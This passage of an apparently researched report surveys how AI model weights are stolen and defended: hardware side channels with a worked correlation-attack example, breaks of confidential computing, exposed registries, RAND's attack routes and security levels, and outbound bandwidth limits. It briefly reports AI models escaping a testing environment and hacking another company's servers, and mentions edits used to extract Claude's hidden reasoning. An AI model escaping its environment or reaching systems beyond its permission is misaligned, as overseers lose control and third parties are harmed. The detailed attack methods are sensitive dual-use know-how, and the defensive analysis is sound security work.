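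AEGIS adds about six milliseconds per request and needs no cooperation from the model's owner. The code that customers must trust is 851 lines long, short enough for an outsider to inspect. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages, and the design assumes that nobody can break the hardware's protection. It is the strongest option considered here for a business that wants an aggregator's convenience without exposing its data. But the operator has to install it, and a transfer station that profits from logs has a strong incentive not to. It also would not have helped Moonshot's customers, because they chose to send their text to Moonshot.

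A contract that forbids a relay to keep logs costs almost nothing and gives an honest aggregator a clear rule. It also gives the model's owner grounds to end the relationship if a breach is discovered. Since the customer can't tell from the answers whether a relay is keeping logs, the contract needs to include a right to inspect the relay's systems. The contract offers no protection against transfer stations, whose operation already breaks the owner's terms.

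The owner can also make the logs less valuable. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning before responding. Since Fable 5.1, it has also stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that come before that reasoning, because such edits are a common way to get Claude to reveal it. These measures work even if the owner never finds the relay, but they protect only the reasoning, so a log of finished code and passing tests is still worth buying.

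## Reading a model from the hardware that runs it

The operator of a relay or network sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Someone who can observe the machine itself also gets signals such as timing, power use and memory traffic, some of which depend directly on the weights. How close the observer can get to the chip largely determines what they can recover. Most of the experiments predate 2025 and used small image-classification networks.

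### Sharing a processor

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one processor. The programs can't read each other's memory, but they share the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data. An attacker's program can fill part of the cache with its own data, wait, and then time how long it takes to read that data back. A slow read means that another program has pushed the data out of the cache.

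Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2020), in *Cache Telepathy*, used cache timings to work out a network's architecture. A network spends most of its time multiplying matrices, which the software does in blocks of a known size, and the timings let an attacker count the blocks. If each block holds 100 rows and the attacker counts eight, the matrix has between 701 and 800 rows. Designers of image networks often choose multiples of 64, so the likely sizes are 704 and 768. The sizes of neighbouring layers must also fit together, which rules out more candidates.

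On a workstation with a four-core Intel Xeon processor, the attack cut the number of possible architectures for VGG-16, a standard image classifier, from 5.4 trillion to 16, and for the deeper ResNet-50 from 6 × 10^46 to 512. An attacker could then train the remaining candidates and keep the best. The attack did not recover any weights. It also worked on models running on an ordinary processor, whereas large language models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs).

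A cloud company could prevent the attack by giving each customer a separate server, but that wastes capacity. Yan and colleagues think reserving part of the cache for each customer is probably better, although it slightly reduces speed.

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) targets the weights themselves by inducing memory errors. Memory chips store bits as electric charge in rows of cells, and rapidly reading the rows on either side of a cell can disturb its charge and flip the bit. Some vulnerable cells flip from 0 to 1 only if the cells directly above and below both hold a 1. The attacker uses such a cell in their own memory and arranges for copies of a secret weight to occupy the rows above and below it. If the attacker's bit flips, the secret bit is very probably a 1. The attack requires only an ordinary program running on the same machine, and it leaves the victim's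 data unchanged.

DeepSteal recovers only some of the bits, so the attacker trains an approximate copy of the model to fill in the rest. For example, if a weight can be anything from 0 to 255 and the attacker knows that its first two bits are 1 and 0, it must lie between 128 and 191, so the training pulls it towards the middle of that range. In the experiment, the attacker already knew the architecture and had up to 10% of the training pictures. The copies of residual networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, correctly classified more than 90% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures.

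### An antenna beside the chip

A chip's power use changes with every operation, and the changing current creates a magnetic field. In 2022 Maia, Xiao and colleagues showed that a $3 sensor on a graphics card's power cable could pick up enough of this field to reveal a neural network's layout. Most other attacks of this kind need an antenna within millimetres of the chip, often with the heat sink removed, so they suit an attacker who owns the device or can take it apart.

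In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) recovered the architectures of models running on Google's Edge TPU, a chip that runs small models in cameras and similar devices. They recorded the chip's emissions while it ran an unknown model. Then they ran models with every plausible first layer on the chip and looked for the one whose emissions best matched that recording. They repeated this for each later layer in turn, which meant trying about 5,500 candidates per layer instead of every combination of layers. Each layer took about three hours, so the largest of their 18 test models, with 242 layers, would take about a month.

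On average they recovered 99.91% of the architecture correctly, but the attack recovers no weights and so does not produce a working copy. AlphaGalileo's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, misleadingly describes this as recreating a stolen model with 99.91% accuracy. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues have since used emissions from the same type of chip to recover a model's inputs, which exposes users' data but doesn't capture the model.

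### How the correlation attack finds a weight

Weights are harder to recover than layouts because each one has only a tiny effect on the signal. The correlation attack detects that effect by combining many recordings. Cryptographers developed it to steal encryption keys, and *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) applied it to neural networks.

A simple processor gives off a slightly stronger signal when it handles a number with more 1s in its binary form. An attacker who knows the inputs can use this to recover a weight. For each possible value of the weight, the attacker multiplies it by the inputs, counts the 1s in the products, and checks how well the counts match the measured signal.

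Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the attacker measures signals of 5.2, 7.1 and 6.0 for inputs of 3, 5 and 7.

| Guess | Products | Products in binary | 1-bits | Correlation with the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 10, 14 | 110, 1010, 1110 | 2, 2, 3 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 9, 15, 21 | 1001, 1111, 10101 | 2, 4, 3 | 0.996 |
| 5 | 15, 25, 35 | 1111, 11001, 100011 | 4, 3, 3 | −0.82 |
| 6 | 18, 30, 42 | 10010, 11110, 101010 | 2, 4, 3 | 0.996 |

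The last column uses the standard correlation coefficient,

ρ = Σ (p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √( Σ (p − p̄)² · Σ (m − m̄)² )

where p is the predicted number of 1-bits, m is the measured signal, and p̄ and m̄ are their averages. It reaches 1 when the predictions and the signal rise and fall exactly together.

The correct guess, 3, scores 0.996, but so does 6, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. The attacker can break the tie using the next step, in which the neuron adds the product to a running total, because the two guesses then predict different patterns of 1-bits. If the total was 1, a weight of 3 produces new totals of 10, 16 and 22, which have two, one and three 1-bits. A weight of 6 produces 19, 31 and 43, which have three, five and four.

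Once the attacker knows one weight, they can calculate the new running total and move on to the next weight. After finishing a layer, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights. Testing every combination of ten 8-bit weights would take 2^80 guesses, but testing them one at a time takes 2,560.

Real signals contain far more noise than this example. Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of recordings the attacker needs. Batina and colleagues used 1,000 recordings to recover a weight on an 8-bit microcontroller, and about twice as many on a 32-bit ARM chip. Their networks had at most a few dozen neurons. In one case they recovered 0.890625 instead of 0.89. An error that small hardly affects a neural network, though it would make an encryption key useless.

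The recordings also revealed the architecture. The researchers could count the neurons by eye. They could also identify each neuron's activation function, the rule it applies to its total, by how long it took. On the 8-bit chip, a ReLU took about 6 microseconds and a sigmoid, a smoother alternative, took about 190. In later tests on the ARM chip, they recovered a network with about 279,000 weights. The copy classified 98.15% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 98.16% for the original.

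### From microcontrollers to graphics processors

A graphics processor performs many calculations at once, so the signal from each is mixed with the others. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) recovered model weights from a graphics processor by physical measurement, and to their knowledge were the first to do so. They attacked two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones, by placing an antenna between electrical components beside the chip.

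| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Processing cores | 128 | 1,024 |
| Format of the weights | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Recordings needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect them | 10 days | 1 day |
| Analysis time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564, from two layers | 316, from one layer |

The researchers targeted a version of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with about 5.3 million parameters, which they had filled with random weights. They recovered less than 0.2% of the model. At six minutes per weight, extracting all of it would take one graphics card about 60 years, or a thousand cards about three weeks. This supports their view that a wealthy company or a state would have the resources to extract a full model, though they themselves did not.

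The deeper layers pose another obstacle on the Orin Nano. The chip multiplies four weights by four inputs and adds the results in a single step, so the attacker would have to test about 4.3 billion combinations of weights. An attacker who can set three of the four inputs to zero can again guess one weight at a time. Horvath and colleagues demonstrated this on a single-layer network, but it is still unknown whether it works deep inside a larger one.

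Analysing a language model with a trillion 8-bit weights at the same rate would take 95 years, even with 100,000 graphics cards. Data-centre chips also have many more processing units than the Jetsons, and a model of that size runs on several chips at once. Horvath and colleagues expect that an attacker could cover a large chip with several antennas, but they did not test this. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey from July, cites their work on the Jetson Nano as evidence that commercial graphics processors are vulnerable, though it puts the number of recordings at about 15 million. The Jetson result is far from a practical attack on a language model in a data centre, but it is a much more serious warning for a company that sells cameras with a valuable model inside.

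Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, but a company can't do that once it has sold the device. It can instead make the signal harder to use. Metal shielding helps until the attacker opens the case. Batina and colleagues suggest shuffling, in which the chip processes a layer's neurons in a new random order each time. With 20 neurons, the one under attack appears at the expected moment in only one recording in 20. That cuts the correlation about twentyfold, so a simple attack needs about 400 times as many recordings.

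Masking gives stronger protection. It combines each weight and input with fresh random numbers before the calculation and removes their effect afterwards, which makes the signal depend on numbers the attacker doesn't know. Masking can slow the chip considerably, so shuffling is more realistic for a device that must respond quickly.

### Touching the board

An attacker who can attach equipment to the circuit board may be able to read a model's weights directly, without statistics. A graphics card has to receive the weights from the main processor before it can run the model, and in an ordinary computer they travel unencrypted over the PCIe bus, which connects the two. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recorded this traffic with a commercial analyser.

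Only 1% to 2% of the recorded packets were useful, and many were out of order. The traffic also didn't show which type of layer the weights belonged to. The researchers therefore ran models they already knew and noted which small program the graphics card used for each type of layer. They could then reconstruct an unknown model from the traffic recorded while it processed a single picture. They tested three picture classifiers on three Nvidia cards, and each reconstruction took between 5 and 17 minutes. The copies had the same weights as the originals and the same accuracy on 10,000 test pictures.

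This attack would suit a company that leases a model, runs it on its own premises and wants to stop paying for it. Rakin and colleagues point out that encrypting the traffic would prevent the attack.

However, encryption doesn't necessarily hide which memory addresses a chip uses. A convolutional layer with 64 filters, each covering a three-by-three patch of 64 channels, has 36,864 weights. If each weight is 8 bits, the chip reads a block of 36,864 bytes, and the block's size is a strong clue to the layer's layout. In 2018, Hua, Zhang and Suh used memory access patterns to recover the architectures of models running on a custom accelerator. They could also tell which weights were zero in designs that skip zeros to save time. Yan and colleagues note that the attacker has to see every memory access, which ordinary customers of a cloud service can't do.

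Unencrypted memory can also be read after the power goes off. It keeps its contents for a short time, and a cold-boot attack reads them before they fade. In their review of earlier work, Kurian and colleagues list one such attack that recovered weights from Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator for small models.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to let an owner run a model on someone else's machine without the operator being able to read the model. The processor encrypts everything it writes to its memory chips and decrypts it when reading it back. The key never leaves the processor, so someone who removes a memory chip or records its traffic gets only encrypted data. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

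The owner also needs evidence that the machine is running the right program, since a dishonest operator could substitute one that saves the weights to disk. Remote attestation provides it in four steps:

1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program it has loaded.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer vouches for.
3. The owner checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved program.
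4. If both are right, the owner sends the key that decrypts the model.

Nvidia extended the system to graphics processors with its H100. In confidential mode, the H100 signs reports about itself and exchanges only encrypted data with the main processor. This encryption blocks the attack by Zhu and colleagues. The H100 doesn't encrypt its memory, but the memory is inside the same sealed package as the chip, where an attacker can't easily attach a probe.

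The arrangement depends on the signing key staying secret. An attacker who obtains it can sign a false report for a machine with no protection, and the owner will send the decryption key to that machine.

### The attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, three teams showed that cheap equipment placed between the processor and its memory could defeat this protection. Each built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

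In *Battering RAM* (2025), De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues built a device for about $50 that sits between the processor and its memory. It behaves normally while the computer starts up and checks its memory. It then redirects some addresses so the attacker can save encrypted data and put it back later. The processor decrypts the old data without detecting the change. The researchers used this to read data protected by Intel's SGX and to make a tampered virtual machine pass attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP.

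*WireTap* (2025), by Seto, Duran and colleagues, describes an attack that only records the traffic. It exploits the fact that the processor always encrypts a given value at a given address in the same way. The attacker can't decrypt the data directly but can recognise a value that has appeared there before. This was enough to recover the secret key with which SGX signs its reports. Each signature uses a new random number k, which must stay secret. The software handles k in small pieces, and the attacker identifies them by their encrypted forms. If h is the fingerprint of the signed message, and r and s are the two halves of the signature, the signing key d is

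d = (s·k − h) / r

with the arithmetic done modulo a public prime number. The attacker already knows everything on the right except k, so learning k for a single signature reveals the key.

In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended the approach to DDR5, the newer memory used in current servers, with equipment costing under $1,000. They recovered signing keys from Intel machines and also attacked AMD's SEV-SNP. With a stolen Intel key, they could make an unprotected model appear to be running under Nvidia's confidential mode, without breaking into the graphics processor's memory.

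Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks are outside the scope of their protection, and AMD said it planned no fix. Nvidia said physical security could reduce the risk. The replies are consistent with the companies' technical documents, but they weaken one of the main reasons for buying confidential computing, which is supposed to exclude the machine's operator, the person best placed to open the server.

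The weakness results from a trade-off. To detect old data and encrypt the same value differently each time, the processor would have to store extra information for every piece of memory and check it on every read. Intel's original version of SGX did this, but the area of memory it protected was far too small for a large model. A software update can't add these checks to chips that lack them, so a model owner who rents such servers in 2026 still depends on the operator's locks, guards and inspections.

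Confidential computing is still worth using because it protects against intruders who break in over the network and administrators without physical access to the machine. An owner can also limit the damage from stolen keys by accepting reports only from individual processors known to be in a guarded data centre, so that an attacker who extracts a key from a server bought second-hand can't use it to obtain the model. Confidential computing offers much weaker protection against a dishonest cloud company or a government that seizes the server. The same limit applies to AEGIS, the relay design that hides customers' text from its operator.

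### Shielding only part of a model

On phones and other small devices, running a whole model in secure hardware can be up to 50 times slower than running it normally. Many designs therefore put only a few layers in the secure hardware and run the rest on the ordinary graphics processor, where the device's owner can read them. The designers assumed that a model with missing layers would be of little use to a thief.

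*No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2023) tested the main designs of this kind and found that they protected models much less well than their designers believed. Developers make most of these models by training a public model further, so an attacker can copy the exposed layers, fill the gaps with the corresponding layers of the public model, and train the result briefly on the target model's answers. The paper found no reliable rule for choosing which layers to hide, because the best choice varied by model and dataset.

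Other designs disguise the exposed weights by rescaling them and changing their order, and the secure hardware corrects the results. *Game of Arrows* (2025) describes how an attacker can undo this for language models. Rescaling a neuron leaves the ratio between its weights unchanged, so a neuron with disguised weights of 20 and −10 probably corresponds to one in the public model with weights of 2.1 and −0.9. Matching the neurons this way restores their order, and comparing the sizes of their weights gives an estimate of the scale.

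Zhang and colleagues propose deciding what to hide before training begins. In their design, TEESlice, the developer leaves the public model unchanged outside the secure area and trains a small set of additional weights that stay inside it. The exposed part contains only what the attacker could download anyway. In their tests, this protected the model as effectively as shielding all of it, with less than a tenth of the overhead of earlier partial designs. It is the best of these options for a developer who builds on a public model, but it doesn't help one whose entire model is secret, because there is no public part to leave outside.

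## Taking the model file while it is stored or moved

An attacker can steal a model by copying its file, which requires no statistical analysis or laboratory equipment. One readable copy is enough, and most models have several between training and use.

### Checkpoints and registries

Training a large model can take months, and machines fail along the way, so the training software regularly saves the current weights in a file called a checkpoint. A checkpoint from the last days of training is almost as good as the finished model. After training, developers put the best version in a model registry, a catalogue from which other systems fetch it. Researchers, engineers, storage administrators and automated programs can often read both the checkpoints and the registry.

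The usual mistake is to leave a password or access key where an intruder can find it. Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, describes attacks that IBM's X-Force Red team has carried out to test clients' security. In one, the attacker enters the company's network through a phishing email and takes over the account of a data scientist, whose notebook (a document for writing and running code) contains the registry's password in plain text. In another, the attacker finds a key to the company's cloud storage in a public code repository.

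That key only let its holder read files, but this was enough to download the models. Owners should therefore restrict reading as strictly as writing, even though read-only access can look harmless because it doesn't let an intruder alter a model. They should also use keys that expire quickly. A thief can also use the registry to choose a target, because it typically holds the versions that performed best.

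### Containers and inference servers

Developers often pack a model and its software into a container image, a bundle that runs the same way on any server. Anyone who can download the image can unpack the model. In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser scanned the internet for container registries, private stores of such images, and found 8,817 that required no password. These held 1,453 different AI models, including some from companies that sell software to cities for recognising faces and traffic offences. Almost half the models were in ONNX, a format that stores the weights unencrypted.

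About 70% of the registries also appeared to accept uploads, which would let an attacker replace a model with a tampered one. Oliveira and Fiser inferred this from the servers' responses. Another researcher tried uploading harmless images to 4,569 open registries and succeeded on 3,719, so the estimate is plausible.

The survey counts models that anyone could have taken, but it doesn't show that anyone did. Some may have been copies of public models. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue therefore lists the survey as an exercise rather than an incident, according to PromptRiskDB's *AI Intellectual Property Theft*, which reproduces the entry. The entry's date of September 2023 is probably too early, because Trend Micro, the security company that ran the survey, says the number of exposed registries had doubled since 2023.

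An inference server holds a model's decrypted weights in memory while the model is in service. The server's administrators can read them, and so can an outsider who exploits a software flaw to run programs with the same privileges. Trend Micro (2025) reported previously unknown flaws in Triton, Nvidia's software for serving models, and in the toolkit that gives containers access to Nvidia's graphics processors.

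The company also found more than 10,000 servers that anyone could reach over the internet without a password. They ran Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine. Many probably held public models that a thief could download anyway. An unpatched flaw in software that serves a company's private model is the more serious risk.

### Customer devices

A model inside a phone app works offline and keeps the user's data on the phone, but everyone who downloads the app receives the model file. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies that unpacked such apps. In 2019, Xu and colleagues searched 16,500 apps from Google Play and extracted 211 models. Developers had disguised 39.2% of the models and encrypted 19.2%. In 2021, Sun and colleagues examined apps from three stores and found that 34% to 76% of the models had no protection, depending on the store. One model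 appeared in more than 80 apps.

Encrypting the file prevents this kind of bulk collection, but the app must decrypt the model before using it. Sun and colleagues monitored running apps and copied the decrypted models from memory, even when the files had three layers of encryption. In some cases, the developer had shipped the decryption key inside the app.

Copying from memory is much slower than unpacking files. The attacker has to make each app load its model, which may require an account, and then recognise the model's format in memory. Even then, the attacker may not know what inputs the model expects or what its outputs mean.

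Samsung and Apple both offer encryption for models in apps. It is worth using because it prevents mass collection of models and has few drawbacks, though decryption may slow the app. Another defence, MMGuard, adds an extra input to the model so that it gives wrong answers unless it receives a secret token. An attacker who can watch the app run could presumably find the token too.

Nayan and colleagues also tested published attacks and defences on real models. Many had no public code or could not be reproduced, and some performed worse than their papers reported. A developer whose model is worth a determined attacker's time should therefore keep it on a server, unless the app must work offline.

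### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays with many participants, such as phones or hospitals. Each round has three steps:

1. A central server sends the current weights to a group of participants.
2. Each participant trains the model briefly on its own data.
3. Each participant sends back the changes to its weights, and the server adds their average to the shared model.

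In the standard version, participants with more data count for more. If participant k has n_k of the n training examples and returns a change of Δ_k, the new weights are

w_new = w + Σ (n_k / n) Δ_k

Suppose one weight is 0.50, and two hospitals with 300 and 100 examples return changes of +0.04 and −0.04. The new weight is 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.04 − 0.25 × 0.04, or 0.52.

This arrangement keeps the training examples away from the server, but it gives the model to every participant. Someone who joins a late round and keeps the file has a nearly finished model. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because participants must decrypt the weights to train them. Secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the participants' changes, protects their data from the server but doesn't keep the model secret.

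The risk grows quickly with the number of participants. If each of 1,000 devices has an independent 0.1% chance of being under an attacker's control, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A small group of hospitals can rely partly on contracts and inspections, but with thousands of phones, the model's owner should either assume that the model will become public or keep some of its layers on the server and accept slower training.

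### Known leaks and thefts

The best-known leaks began with people who had received the model legitimately. In February 2023, Meta released its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu. Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed that it was a compressed copy of one of its older models, leaked by an employee of an early customer.

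The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites both leaks in its study of weight security and judges that at least one of the models, and perhaps both, was among the strongest at the time. Nobody could recall the copies once they had spread. Encryption in storage and transit would not have helped, because the recipients were entitled to readable files. Meta and Mistral could have prevented the leaks by hosting the models themselves, but outside researchers would then have had less freedom to study and modify them.

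The main insider case involved trade secrets about AI computing systems, not model weights. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information. Prosecutors said Ding uploaded them to a personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. Ding also founded a company in China that planned to train large AI models. In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

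In August the judge set aside the espionage counts in that verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. The seven theft convictions remained.

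Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered nearly $190,000 in restitution. The United States then imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

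In a more recent insider case, prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. A court has ordered the engineer to stay in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. A recorder could pick up plans and technical details, but it could not copy a file of weights.

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI systems broke out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*. The systems ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and reached hundreds of stored secrets at OpenAI, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). The incident is not known to have involved weight theft, but the attackers in Hawkins's scenarios used stolen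 passwords and keys to reach model files.

As of early December 2026, no theft of a leading company's current weights is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because someone posted the files, whereas a government or competitor would have good reason to keep a stolen model secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

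### How outbound limits buy time

A file of S bytes contains 8S bits, so a connection that carries R bits per second takes 8S / R seconds to transfer it. The one-terabyte language model in the earlier examples would take about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. An owner who limits outbound traffic to the lower rate therefore has about three months to notice the theft instead of about one day.

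The extra time helps the owner only if they are monitoring for theft. If, for example, monitoring has a 5% chance of catching the thief on any given day, the thief's chance of finishing a transfer that takes T days is 0.95^T. This is 95% at the higher transfer rate and under 1% at the lower one.

A thief can shorten the transfer by storing each weight in fewer bits. RAND advises owners to assume that the thief will take a 4-bit version, because such versions still perform decently. The thief may also need only some of the weights. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which only a few sub-networks process each token, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. The thief can also split the file across several connections, which speeds up the transfer if each connection has its own rate limit.

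| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file, at 8 bits per weight | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 93 days | 1% |
| All the weights, at 4 bits each | 500 gigabytes | 11 hours | 46 days | 9% |
| A quarter of the weights, at 4 bits each | 125 gigabytes | 3 hours | 12 days | 55% |
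| The same quarter, over ten separately limited connections | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 94% |

RAND therefore recommends treating the file as no more than a tenth of its actual size and limiting the total traffic across all connections. With a total limit, attackers gain nothing by splitting the file between connections, though they can still gain by compressing it.

Deciding how low to set the limit is harder. For researchers who run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests a combined limit of less than 1% of the file's size per year. It also gives an example in which 50 accounts may each take out one gigabyte a month. For a one-terabyte model, those accounts could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of the file's size, which is more than the entire 4-bit version. The account quotas would need to be much smaller to stay within the combined limit.

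To protect against state hackers, RAND suggests limiting all traffic leaving the place where the weights are stored to about 5% of the file's size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 13 kilobits per second. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and each token takes four bytes, the connection could carry about eight answers at a time. A service answering 100,000 customers at once would need 160 megabits per second, enough to transfer the whole file in 14 hours.

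Strict limits are much easier to apply to storage and research machines than to servers that answer customers. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits would be extremely useful without hampering legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would harm that work.

The protections Anthropic introduced for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 included limits on outbound bandwidth. Anthropic expected eventually to set these limits low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected, "even if an attacker has otherwise significantly compromised our systems" (quoted by the website AI for Less Suffering). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default.

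Blocking by default makes the limits more useful, because a thief must first find a permitted route or open a new one. But Anthropic's 2026 statement does not give the permitted rates, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

Even a very low bandwidth limit would not prevent thefts like Ding's. Two thousand pages of text take up only a few megabytes, which a 1-megabit-per-second connection can carry within a minute or two.

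### RAND's attack routes

RAND's study covers far more than outbound traffic. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories.

| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software that the owner hasn't updated |
| Stealing or misusing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password |
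| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Using a hidden back door in an encryption product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Extracting or distilling the model through its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Measuring signals that leak from the hardware |
| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre |
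| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with software that the owner uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee |

The experts estimated how likely each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced states, would be to succeed with each route. They judged that eight of the 38 routes were probably feasible only for the two strongest classes. A company that plans only for criminals could overlook those eight.

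Any one of these routes can be enough to steal a model. A company can encrypt its main storage, vet its staff and guard its buildings, and still lose the model because a researcher left a spare copy on an old server. RAND therefore advises owners to bring every category up to a given standard before spending heavily on a higher standard for one of them.

The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, not measured success rates. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the danger from insiders. They disagreed much more about what the strongest states can do, especially with side channels or large stocks of secret software flaws. Public evidence is also hardest to find for these attacks.

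### RAND's five security levels

RAND then defined five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop, and listed the measures each level would need. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures it adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption, restricted access and a record of who used the files |
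| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, with every copy tracked |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of the weights, and two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, outbound limits built into hardware, confidential computing and four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for models in public use, and eight layers |

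SL3 is the first level at which even people authorised to use the weights can't read the file freely. They must use a program that returns only limited results, or work in a sealed room from which they can't take electronic devices. A program that returns one weight on request is not safe enough, because someone could call it repeatedly until they had the whole model. Many existing tools for debugging models and studying how they work internally give full access, so they would not meet this requirement.

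SL3 also limits how many people can copy the weights. RAND suggests no more than 20, with several people approving each copy. Some of the experts thought a company could not secure its weights without limiting access to a few dozen people or fewer. Others thought this limit was unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND believed in 2024 that no organisation could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. Experts disagreed widely about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels are therefore a useful checklist, but meeting one does not guarantee protection against the attackers listed for it. The case for SL1 and SL2 is much stronger because the experts largely agreed on what those levels need.

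### Where companies say they stand

Anthropic uses its own security standard, ASL-3, instead of RAND's levels. Like SL3, it covers criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It is narrower than SL3 on insiders, because it requires protection only against "basic insider risk" and excludes sophisticated insiders and those working for a state. Anthropic's policy changelog shows that an earlier version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, so the change made the commitment easier to meet.

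Anthropic's statement of August 2026 describes further work that began in April, when the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems containing weights. It was also concerned that its own models might break out of its systems, or that attackers might use AI models to break in. These measures are substantial, but the statement does not say how many people and programs still have access.

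Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework uses RAND's security levels and recommends higher ones as models gain more dangerous abilities. These recommendations are targets for future models and do not show which level the company has reached.

*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic probably falls short of its own security standard. Under that standard, Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams, but Claude runs in data centres owned by other large technology companies, whose staff have physical access to the machines. Whether this breaks the promise depends on how well Anthropic's safeguards work against those staff, which the public can't check.

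A staged theft would provide better evidence than a security level. An independent team could try to remove a dummy file the size of the real model, first as an outside hacker and then with an employee's access, and publish how far it got before anyone noticed. This would not require revealing the owner's exact limits or the weaknesses the team found. RAND already includes attempts to remove the weights among the tests for SL4.

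## What an attacker can do with a captured model

The owner of a stolen model can't log, limit or stop what an attacker does with it. The attacker can run the model a million times in private, keep the inputs that work, and use only those against the real system. Hosted services usually check requests and answers with separate programs, so a thief who takes only the weights can run the model without those checks.

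The owner also loses the ability to correct mistakes in the stolen copy, which is as hard to recall as a model whose weights have been published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it has published the model's weights and people download them more than 3 million times a month.

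### Inputs that fool the original

An adversarial input is one that an attacker has altered, often only slightly, to make a model give the wrong answer. The simplest method takes a single step:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original input and L is the loss, this time measured against the right answer. The gradient ∇L lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the input increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1, so every number in the input moves by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

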